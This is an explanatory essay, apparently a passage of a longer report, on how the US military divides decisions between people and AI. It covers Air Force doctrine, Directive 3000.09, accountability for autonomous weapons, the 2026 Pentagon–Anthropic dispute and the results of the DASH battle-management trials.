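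The note distinguishes automation (a narrow task without choice) from autonomy (varied tasks towards several goals). An autopilot that holds a height is automation. An aircraft that searches an area, avoids a new radar and turns back when short of fuel is autonomous, because it has to balance one goal against another. The distinction describes how broad the machine's work is, not how dangerous it is. A mine that explodes under anything heavy enough is dangerous, but it counts as automation because it performs a narrow, repetitive task without choice.

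The note also gives the three usual loop terms, without endorsing them. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person before it acts (roughly level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it (roughly levels 6 and 7). With a human *out of the loop*, the machine acts without waiting for a person or being supervised by one (roughly the top of the scale).

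The Air Force had good reason to keep some distance from these terms, which describe where a person stands in the process but not what they can see or how long they have to think. An officer who follows one drone for an hour, with a clear picture and a working stop button, is only on the loop, but would probably exercise far more judgement than an officer in the loop who must approve a new target every ten seconds from a list that a program has written.

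Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which loop people mean. Heat-seeking missiles have steered themselves since the 1950s, so nobody is in the loop during the flight, but a pilot chose to fire at a particular aircraft. Most of the judgement has already happened when the pilot delegates only the last twenty seconds, while much of it is still to come when people release a drone over a province for a week.

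According to the note, people are needed partly because AI "lacks context sensitivity and reasoning". As a general statement, this was already doubtful in April 2025. Developers had by then released language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, and some could solve difficult competition mathematics problems. Such models also respond to context, in the sense that they answer the same question differently when the text before it changes. Like the Marine remark about "current" artificial intelligence, the claim can go out of date.

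A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend, which is that machines often lack context they could have used. A colonel may distrust a certain allied unit, for example, but nobody enters that into the planning system. A better model will not supply such facts, although staff could supply some by writing more down.

### Matching judgement to the cost of an error

The rule about tolerable and grave errors resembles a calculation that any insurance clerk would recognise. Suppose a machine's output is wrong with probability *p*, a human check catches a share *r* of its errors, each error costs *L*, and each check costs *c*, including the cost of delay. A check is worth making when

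*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

A supply squadron could use this for spare parts. Suppose a program forecasts next month's demand for 5,000 kinds of part, and one forecast in ten is wrong enough to matter. A typical error costs the squadron $400 in idle stock or rush delivery. A sergeant's review of a forecast takes half an hour, worth $30, and catches half the errors. The average review then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × $400, or $20, less than the $30 it costs. Reviewing every part would also take 2,500 hours a month. The squadron should accept some mistakes and let the program place ordinary orders.

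The result is different for a part whose absence would ground a bomber. If grounding the bomber costs $50,000, a review saves $2,500 on average, so the sergeant should do one even though the program and its error rate are the same.

*L* matters far more in a strike. Suppose a program studies drone video and labels vehicles as missile launchers, and is wrong about two labels in a hundred, a fifth as often as the parts program. An analyst who catches half its errors still prevents one wrong attack for every hundred labels, and a wrong attack may kill a family in a lorry, which cannot be put right later as a parts error can. The analyst should therefore check where the vehicle came from, who else uses the road and whether another sensor confirms the label, and a commander should decide whether destroying the launcher is worth the danger to people nearby.

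No one can credibly put a dollar figure on *L* here. The fire commander who weighed his department's reputation against a gas explosion had the same difficulty. But applying the rule only requires recognising that the loss is of a different order, and nearly anybody would recognise that in this case.

A human check is worth something only if *r* is well above zero. An analyst who has three seconds to look at the same blurred image the program used, with the program's label already printed across it, may catch almost no errors. Keeping a person nearby then adds little more than delay and a signature. The Air Force warns in the note that people may lose experience. If they do, *r* will fall over the years even if the procedure stays the same.

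Errors that are tolerable individually can also be serious when many occur at once. The parts program was trained on peacetime flying, so if a war triples the flying hours, it may underestimate demand for thousands of parts in the same week and leave the whole wing short. The sergeant, checking forecasts one by one, would never see an error that seemed serious. A sensible commander would let the program order parts but have someone watch the total, and would take back control when the pattern of flying changed.

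"A strike" and "logistics" are therefore too broad to delegate as single units. AFCEA, a defence communications association, reports that an Air Force team working on the service's battle management network has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control to separate human roles from machine roles. That seems about the right level of detail for applying the rule. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands a squadron that runs such experiments, told AFCEA that humans would always make the final decision.

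### When waiting is dangerous too

The rule works well for spare parts and for most planned strikes because a person has time in both cases. It is harder to apply when an error would be grave and the deadline is short.

If an air base's radar detects an incoming missile 30 kilometres away, and the missile flies at one kilometre a second, it will arrive in 30 seconds. If the radar needs 5 seconds to establish the missile's course and an interceptor needs 10 to reach it, 15 seconds remain for a decision. If twelve missiles arrive together, an officer has little more than one second for each. Shooting at a friendly aircraft would be a grave error, as would letting a missile hit a crowded shelter, so the rule calls for closer human judgement than the time allows.

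In the calculation, *c* has become as large as *L*. The rule covers how serious a machine's error would be, but a commander also has to count the harm done while a person thinks.

People can still exercise judgement here if they do it beforehand. They can decide when to switch the automatic mode on, which speeds and directions count as hostile, and which corridors friendly aircraft should use. They can also switch the mode off when the attack ends. The officer now sets the conditions for shooting instead of judging each shot, and those conditions take the form of the if-then contract that the Air Force finds too rigid for its own people.

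A contract of this kind fails in cases its writers did not foresee. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on its way home, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, partly because the criteria for that class were very broad. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were in the loop, but whoever wrote the criteria had already made the most important judgement.

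Automatic action under time pressure can also be clearly right. Since 2014 Air Force F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls it up. Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a conscious pilot would already have acted. In 2016 a student over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn and his jet dived. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover, but the system recovered the jet first. The system has saved more than ten pilots, who would have died if its decisions had required closer human judgement.

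Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, was right to doubt the machine. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when the computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. With only minutes to decide, he reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles, that the satellites were new, and that no ground radar had confirmed the launches, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov could risk doubting the warning because Soviet submarines and surviving silos could still have retaliated if he had been wrong, whereas an F-16 pilot at 500 feet has no comparable backup.

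A commander therefore needs to know what happens if nobody acts. If inaction is safe or recoverable, a short deadline is a poor reason to leave people out of the decision, because the machine can be made to wait. If inaction would be disastrous, people have to make their judgements earlier. The base under attack is the hardest of these cases because people can die if the system fires wrongly or fails to fire, and the balance between those risks changes each time a friendly aircraft takes off.

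### Complicated and complex problems

AFDN 25-1 also divides work between people and machines by type of problem. Machines suit complicated problems, which have a stable structure even if they have very many parts. Complex problems, whose rules change while people are working on them, need human judgement. The Marine Corps had made a similar distinction in 1996 between a complicated machine and a complex battle.

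Rerouting an airlift is mostly a complicated problem. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace, and the Air Force's airlift centre rerouted nearly 400 missions, including flights carrying patients. AFDP 3-0.1 cites this as an example of good control during execution. The ash cloud grounded hundreds of aircraft, but it drifted with the wind and, unlike an enemy, did not react to the new routes. A program with a good forecast, a list of airfields and a list of priorities could do most of the rerouting, though a person would still have to decide whether a patient goes ahead of ammunition.

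The note's example of a complex problem is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing an enemy that the response would be unbearable. Its success depends on what foreign leaders believe, and their beliefs change with what each side does. An alert meant as a precaution can look like preparation for a first strike. If an enemy learned that a program set the alert level, it could also try small provocations until it found out what the program did not respond to.

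The distinction fills a gap in the rule about errors by showing when engineers can measure the error rate, *p*. They can measure it in a stable problem, because last year's forecasts are a fair guide to next year's. When the structure of the problem changes, the measured rate is out of date. Nobody has an error rate for nuclear deterrence. No two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war, so the records contain only years in which deterrence held or nobody meant to attack, and they don't show which years were which.

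That is a good reason to distrust people as well as machines. Kahneman and Klein would trust an intuition only if it came from practice with clear feedback, and no president or general has had such practice in deterring a nuclear attack. The Air Force therefore cannot base its case for human judgement here on a record of success.

Another reason is that leaders can argue with one another and change their minds. In October 1962 several of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and days of discussion moved the group towards a blockade. A further reason is that leaders on both sides fear death and can guess that their opponents do too, which gives them some insight into each other without any data on past nuclear wars. Neither reason rules out help from a machine. A program that pointed out how a proposed alert might look from Moscow could be very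 useful in a discussion like the one in 1962.

The line is best applied to a particular problem at a particular time. Forecasting demand for spare parts is complicated in peacetime. Once an enemy begins to sink the ships that carry the parts, forecasters face an opponent who adapts, and the peacetime error rate is no longer a reliable guide. Part of deterrence is merely complicated. A missile's flight time, for example, follows from physics, and computers should calculate it.

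### "Rules-based processing" and the Marine alternative

The note defines autonomy in terms of "rules-based processing", which describes expert systems well but learned models badly. The phrase covers learned models only if "rules" is read so broadly that it also covers pocket calculators, and then it does not help to define autonomy.

The Air Force clearly had learned systems in mind elsewhere. *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* announced a note on the promise and risks of both machine learning and autonomous systems. By then, learned programs had already flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights. In its 2009 flight plan, the Air Force had written that autonomous targeting systems "must be capable of learning", which is closer to present technology than the 2025 definition.

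The wording could mislead a commander. Someone who believes that an aircraft follows rules will expect to read them, find the wrong one and forbid it. But people mostly have to discover a learned system's limits by testing it in many conditions. Retraining can also change its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect, so a commander who trusted the old version with a task has no guarantee that the new one deserves the same authority until someone has tested it.

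Otherwise, Air Force doctrine is closer to Marine doctrine than the note's wording suggests. AFDP 3-0.1 defines understanding as "knowledge that has been synthesized and had judgment applied", which nearly matches the top level of the Marine hierarchy. MCDP 6 calls that step purely human, but the Air Force writes that human-machine teaming may aid "all forms of military decision-making".

The two approaches differ when a task needs little judgement but an error could be grave. Before a transport aircraft takes off, somebody has to calculate whether its cargo is balanced. A load too far back can make the aircraft uncontrollable and kill everyone aboard. The Marine Corps would call this a rote procedure and give it to a computer. The Air Force rule, read literally, calls for close human judgement because the error is grave. The Marine approach is better for the calculation itself, since the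 best way to check arithmetic is with another calculation. A person is more useful in the cargo hold, checking that the pallets are in the positions listed on the form.

The Air Force has the better approach to small decisions that require judgement. For example, a program could choose which of two routine briefings a colonel reads first, and a bad choice would waste only a few minutes. Marine doctrine gives reason to hesitate even here, because the choice depends on what matters to that colonel on that day. The Air Force would let the program try, and the staff would soon learn whether it chose well.

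Suppose, though, that the program ranks every report that reaches a headquarters. Nearly all its mistakes waste only minutes, so it seems to qualify for much freedom. In the Marines' story, it would have had to rank Captain Knutsen's report of an armoured column on ground that no vehicle could cross. A program that had learned from past reports might well have put it near the bottom. Somebody would have had to understand the report first to know that this ranking was the one grave error among thousands of tolerable ones.

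## Judgement as authority and responsibility for the use of force

In the Marines' story, Captain Takashima understands what the enemy column means and where to meet it, which is all that judgement means in the information hierarchy. But he has no authority to send the battalion south, so he shouts for his radio operator and tries to reach the colonel. A program that put Captain Knutsen's report at the top of the list would have no such authority either. Takashima lacks judgement in the sense that matters most in rules about weapons, where the word refers to the role of someone who has the authority to decide and must answer for the result, whether or not they are good at deciding.

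### Authority and responsibility in MCDP 6

The U.S. Marine Corps bases all command and control on a commander's authority over subordinates. The organisation and the law confer official authority through rank and position, while the other members of the unit confer personal authority based on the commander's experience, character and example. Most effective commanders have a good deal of both.

In Marine Corps doctrine, responsibility means accountability for results, and it must accompany authority "in like measure". A Marine who has to achieve a result also needs the authority to start the necessary actions. Lieutenant Connors, for example, is ordered into the thorns and expects her superiors to complain about her slow progress, but they have not left her free to take the faster route.

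Authority can also move during a fight. At the crossroads, Takashima learns that Schuler, who commands the neighbouring company, has attached one of Takashima's platoons to his own company without asking. Takashima is about to object but realises that he is too busy to direct the platoon, that it is fighting Schuler's battle, and that it ought to answer to Schuler.

Late that night the commanding general declines to read the new order for his whole force because he is too tired to focus his eyes. His chief of staff, Colonel Westerby, who knows his intent, reads the two pages, initials them and has them sent. The general has delegated nearly all the thinking, but under Marine doctrine a commander keeps "the final responsibility for success".

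A computer could have drafted that order without changing the arrangement. If a computer had also replaced Westerby, the order would have gone out before anyone who could answer for it had read it. The general would still have been responsible for the order, even though no person had judged it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Defense Department policy applies the same idea to weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept those words when it reissued the directive as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

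The directive defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that steers itself towards four tanks on a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator chose those four. A drone instructed to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, because the drone selects which tanks to attack.

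The directive and the Air Force use "autonomous" differently. A drone that circles until it detects a certain kind of radar, then dives on it, performs one narrow task. That would probably count as automation under AFDN 25-1, but the drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive, because the department's definition depends on who or what picks the target, and even a very simple machine can pick one.

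The Department of Defense attaches several duties to its requirement for human judgement. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily and know how to switch its functions on and off. The people who authorise, direct or operate it must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 text incorporates, also require personnel to use judgement and care "while remaining responsible" for what they develop and use.

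The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement over the use of force means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it, so a person need not approve each shot. For example, a commander might release radar-hunting drones over a stretch of desert for 40 minutes after checking that only the enemy operates that kind of radar there. That could satisfy the directive even though nobody approves the individual attacks.

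Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the department fields them. A weapon is exempt if an operator supervises it, it fires only at equipment, and it protects a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack. This exemption would normally cover the base under missile attack, the hardest case for the Air Force's rule about risk. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for the defence of drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

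### What the phrase leaves open

The 2023 revision clarified the review process but did not specify a level of judgement. Experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) note that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles and a flowchart of the review, but still did not forbid autonomous weapons. The department also removed "human" before "operator" in its main definition, though the same glossary defines an operator as a person.

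Nobody has specified how much judgement is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible" term and says the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the earlier text, including the wording on appropriate judgement.

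Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because any rule loose enough for defending a base against missiles would be far too loose for a drone hunting people in a town. But the flexibility lets the reviewing officials largely decide what the phrase means, and outsiders see little of how they do so. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has asked for annual reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029, so its defence committees should learn more than the public does.

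The words "designed to allow" mean that a system must make it possible for an operator to exercise judgement. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to do so, but neither requirement guarantees that a tired operator will check a target.

The directive may have a larger gap in its scope. It excludes cyber operations, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that helps a weapon find or rank targets can count as part of that weapon. A headquarters program that compiles a target list for many different weapons might influence more deaths than any one drone, but it is harder to classify and arguably falls outside the directive.

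### The directive's status in 2026

The 2023 text may soon change. In late March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's current title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year.

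The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the last confirmed version, and anyone applying it should check whether it has been replaced. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should have a record of it.

In the memorandum, the White House asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command and that people can control, but it does not repeat the phrase about human judgement. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, a definition that could be met by a person who only watches and intervenes. The update may still keep the older phrase, since the president did not order its removal, but the memorandum does not require the update to keep it.

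### Forecasts, and what outcomes are worth

Authority matters partly because a decision requires more than information. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay develop this point in *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), arguing that machine learning makes prediction inexpensive. They use "prediction" broadly to mean inferring missing information from existing data, such as what a photograph shows or where a convoy will be tomorrow. They reserve "judgement" for deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.

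Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" more narrowly than the Marine Corps does. They would count much of what Takashima did, including working out where the column was heading, as prediction, and only his choice to risk his company to stop it as judgement.

Suppose two commanders in different places are each watching a lorry parked under trees. The same program gives both an estimate of an 80 per cent chance that the lorry hides a rocket launcher and a 20 per cent chance that it belongs to a farmer whose family is inside. Both accept that a launcher, if left alone, will put the nearest runway out of use by morning. The first commander needs that runway tonight to fly wounded people out of a besieged town, but the second has another runway.

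Each scores the outcomes against doing nothing, which counts as zero. Both give −100 to killing the family. The first gives +50 to saving the runway, and the second gives it +10. The expected value of a strike is then:

- First commander: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = +20
- Second commander: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

The first should strike and the second should hold fire. Neither has misread the forecast. With these values, the first needs to be at least 67 per cent sure that the lorry is a launcher, and the second at least 91 per cent sure. (The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so 100/150 and 100/110.)

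Real commanders have other options, and the law of war does not let them attack just because the total is positive. Both commanders would have to do everything feasible to identify the lorry. If another sensor raised the chance of a launcher to 95 per cent, the second commander's total would become +4.5, and a strike would make sense in that case too. Better prediction can therefore change a decision, but only after somebody has decided how much value to place on the runway and the family.

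The −100 is a position the commander takes on behalf of a government, within its orders and the law, rather than a measurement that can be right or wrong. Other people may demand that the commander defend it. Given enough records of past strikes, a program could estimate how commanders had weighed runways against families and apply the same weights to new cases, which might work well for routine choices. But the program would only be predicting what earlier commanders would have chosen, and whoever allows it to act on that prediction adopts the figure and has to defend it.

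Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier. They expect automation to work best where the data are good and people agree on what they want, but both conditions are often missing in war. They also expect enemies to attack the data and exploit disagreements about aims. Their argument shows that someone has to supply the values, but not that someone has to do so for every shot.

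### The responsibility argument

Many people believe that a person must decide each killing for a moral reason, whatever machines become able to do. A simple version of their argument goes:

1. Someone must be able to answer for every killing in war.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Therefore a machine must not decide whom to kill.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody but the decision-maker can answer for a decision. Otherwise, somebody else might answer for what the machine decided.

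The philosopher Robert Sparrow defended something close to that missing premise in *Killer Robots* (2007) by asking who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it would sometimes choose badly, and a machine that learns can act in ways they never programmed. The commanding officer deployed it, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the officer for the choice of targets if the machine truly makes that choice itself. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough independence to act unpredictably but not enough understanding to bear full responsibility.

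The claim that machines cannot be held responsible for their actions seems correct for now. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off, and a language model can produce a fluent apology, but a bereaved family would hardly feel that anyone had been held to account. Even a machine that made half as many mistakes as a soldier could not stand trial for the mistakes it did make.

A human decision makes it possible to hold someone to account but does not ensure that this happens, which weakens the claim that someone must be able to answer for the use of force. People were involved at every step when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. No one was court-martialled, though the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that they are asking for the possibility of accountability, not a guarantee.

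Most of the disagreement is about the missing premise. Commanders already answer for things they do not decide in detail, and a machine's actions might be another example. A gunner can't steer a shell after firing it, but he knows roughly how far shells scatter and is responsible for accepting that risk. A captain can't foresee everything a lieutenant will do, but the lieutenant carries part of the responsibility. A lieutenant who shoots prisoners against orders is guilty of a crime. Under international law, the captain may also be guilty if he knew or should have known, and failed to prevent the crime or see that it was punished.

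An autonomous weapon is not quite like a shell, because it may be less predictable, or like a lieutenant, because it cannot share the blame. If a commander tests one thoroughly, confines it to a small area and follows every rule, and it still attacks a school bus for a reason no one could have foreseen, nobody may be guilty. Sparrow was right that this can happen, but it can also happen with ordinary machines. If the brakes of a well-maintained army lorry fail and it kills a pedestrian, nobody may be to blame, and few people conclude that armies should stop using lorries.

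The Marine definition helps here because accountability for results covers more than guilt. If a ship runs aground while its captain is asleep and another officer has the watch, the captain still has to explain what happened and may lose his command, even if no court would convict him. A commander can be accountable for an autonomous weapon in the same way.

That is fair only if the commander had authority "in like measure". For a machine, this means a real chance to learn its limits, confine it and stop it. A sergeant who must sign for a program's targets without any of those powers is there mainly to absorb the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to take the impact.

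A complete ban might also lead to more deaths. The Congressional Research Service cites another government paper from 2018, which argued that automated targeting could let weapons strike more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If that proved true of a particular weapon, it would be hard to justify risking more civilian deaths by requiring a less accurate human decision just so that someone could be blamed. The commander could instead be held responsible for choosing the more accurate weapon.

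The responsibility argument therefore does not rule out every machine that selects targets, but it does support a demand that nobody field a weapon unless some commander can vouch for how it will behave. Directive 3000.09 comes fairly close to this by requiring tests, limits on time and area, and new testing after changes. The demand will be harder to meet for learned systems.

### The dispute over who sets the limits

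American officials have described the human role in quite different ways in 2026. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that Major General John Jarrard, who then led the 4th Marine Division, said at an exhibition in Washington, "We're not going to outsource kill, no-kill decisions to an algorithm." His reason was that each Marine has "a well calibrated moral compass".

The general's reason is about character and skill, so someone could in principle test it, and some Marines would do worse than others. His promise not to outsource the decision is about the human role, and it would stand even if a machine proved to have better moral judgement. The promise is also stricter than the directive, which lets an approved weapon select targets after a person has activated it, and his remark at an exhibition does not change that policy.

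Joint doctrine on targeting, which covers how all the services decide what to attack, seems to be moving the other way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The revision describes an expected shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas.

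A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official described present practice and the doctrine described the future, so both accounts can be true. But the word "critical", like "appropriate" in the directive, leaves room for argument about which decisions need a person.

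The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disagreed over who may set such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the military's use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and held that a supplier should not dictate its operational decisions. It declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

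OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The terms it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This restriction may exclude less than it appears to, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but not manual control. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight technology companies, according to Task & Purpose.

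The June memorandum made the government's position policy. The White House told agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system on which American forces depend, or to degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many see the contract clause as a response to the fight with Anthropic. They add that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

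Some of the disagreement came from loose vocabulary. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. Under the directive, a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Someone who uses "fully autonomous" only for weapons that nobody can override means a much smaller group. Two people who both promise to keep humans involved could therefore still disagree about whether to field the same drone.

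The Marine rule about authority and responsibility supports the government's position that a company should not be able to switch off a commander's equipment during a battle, because the company is not responsible for the outcome. The rule has much less bearing on what a company may refuse to sell. It also gives the Pentagon a reason to listen to its suppliers, because a commander who is responsible for a model needs to know where it fails, and the people who built it may be the first to find out.

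## What trials of AI in military planning have found

A commander who has to answer for a program needs to know how often it is right, and on what kind of work. The Air Force began to measure this in April 2025, the month it issued its AI note. In its trials, software has drawn up parts of a battle plan much faster than trained crews, and in one trial much more accurately. However, the comparisons were seldom on equal terms, and no published result involves an enemy who had studied the software.

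### The first two DASH trials

The Air Force calls these trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from companies that the Air Force has not named, spend up to two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas writing a tool for one narrow task. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from radar screens, try it in a simulated fight. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* explains that the tasks come from an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 specific choices. The software had to do the following:

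- April 2025 (DASH 1): propose what a force could do about something on the screen, such as attack, rescue or resupply it.
- July 2025 (DASH 2): match weapons to a target.
- September 2025 (DASH 3): build a course of action, with supporting aircraft, routes and timings.
- May 2026 (MASH, for "Multi-DASH"): do all three in sequence.
- July 2026 (a further DASH): recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action.

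*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes the first trial, in which American and Canadian battle managers fought one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, they made decisions seven times as fast on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the battle managers had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was about the same as theirs.

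This design favours the software somewhat, because the crews had already practised when they received the tools. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of the software from that of practice. But practice seldom makes people seven times faster within two weeks, so much of the gain probably came from the software.

The software had to find actions that were possible, permissible and desirable. It applied rules of engagement (orders about when a force may shoot) that people with authority had written, so the task did not require the judgement needed to set those limits.

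In the second trial, six companies and a team of Air Force engineers built tools that ranked the weapons available against a target. One attack may need weapons from two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link, and the choice also depends on the weather and the risk to civilians. The developers often sat beside the battle managers, who told them what the software was getting wrong.

Reports of the gain in speed vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines recommended weapons 16 times as fast as people. Major General Robert Claude, who works with the same team, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the software was 400 times as fast per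 plan (0.8 seconds against 320). The software produced its ten plans 120 times as fast as the staff produced their three.

None of these ratios includes the time a person needs to choose a solution. Two of the tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions for a single target. The tools ranked their solutions to spare people that work, but the published figures don't show how often the first few on the list are right, which is mostly what a battle manager needs to know.

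### What the errors had in common

Official and press accounts of accuracy in DASH 2 seem to conflict. According to a Department of War release, the software was about as accurate as people. Claude told reporters that the plans were not always viable, and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the Air Force's enthusiastic announcement. Both accounts can be true, because people also make plans that would not work. But a tool that has the same error rate as a person and produces thirty times as many proposals will also produce thirty times as many bad ones.

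Claude's example was a heat-seeking weapon that the software proposed using in cloudy weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports the same error. It resembles the failure of an expert system more than the fabrications language models are known for, because somebody had left out a factor, as with the rules that classified power lines as helicopters.

The Department of War also says that a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This estimate, which does not come from a second test, suggests that one fault caused at least two thirds of the tool's errors. A single fault is easier for engineers to repair, but 300 proposals give a commander less choice than their number implies if a third of them contain the same mistake. Human planners also make mistakes, but two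 planners may well make different ones.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the service's battle management programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow at first, so that operators still have a good sense of what the results should look like. This would work for the heat-seeking weapon, since a battle manager who looks at the forecast can spot the error, but it would work less well for a satellite or a Navy missile that the battle manager has never used.

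Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part, had this difficulty. He told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He found the software useful because it showed him options he would not otherwise have considered, but he said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The fire commander at the overpass overlooked a rope for a similar reason. Trained intuition quickly supplies familiar answers, and a program that lists every available tool can help planners notice less familiar ones.

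### When the software beat the crews

The third trial is the strongest evidence against the general claim that machines cannot plan. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, while American, Canadian and British crews took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

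Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists a range of problems: planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables showing how well various missiles and jammers worked. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, but many of the people forgot or misremembered some of the briefing under pressure.

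He also gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The Air Force had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked without their usual networks and data, which are classified.

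These people were not experts in the task, so their intuitions did not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trust. The trial therefore compared software with stressed beginners, and its result is weak evidence of how the software would compare with officers who had practised such problems for years. But a large war would probably force many battle managers into unfamiliar work, so the comparison is still useful to the Air Force.

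The company behind the best tool had also helped its software by cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form the program could use. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to do that again each time the situation changed. The simulation did not include weather, although weather was behind Claude's example of an error two months earlier. Organisers announced the effects of weather themselves, for example by closing an airfield.

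The 97 per cent is also the score of the best tool from seven teams, while the 48 per cent describes the human plans in general. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Even so, a gap of 49 points is hard to attribute to chance unless the crews produced very few plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good start.

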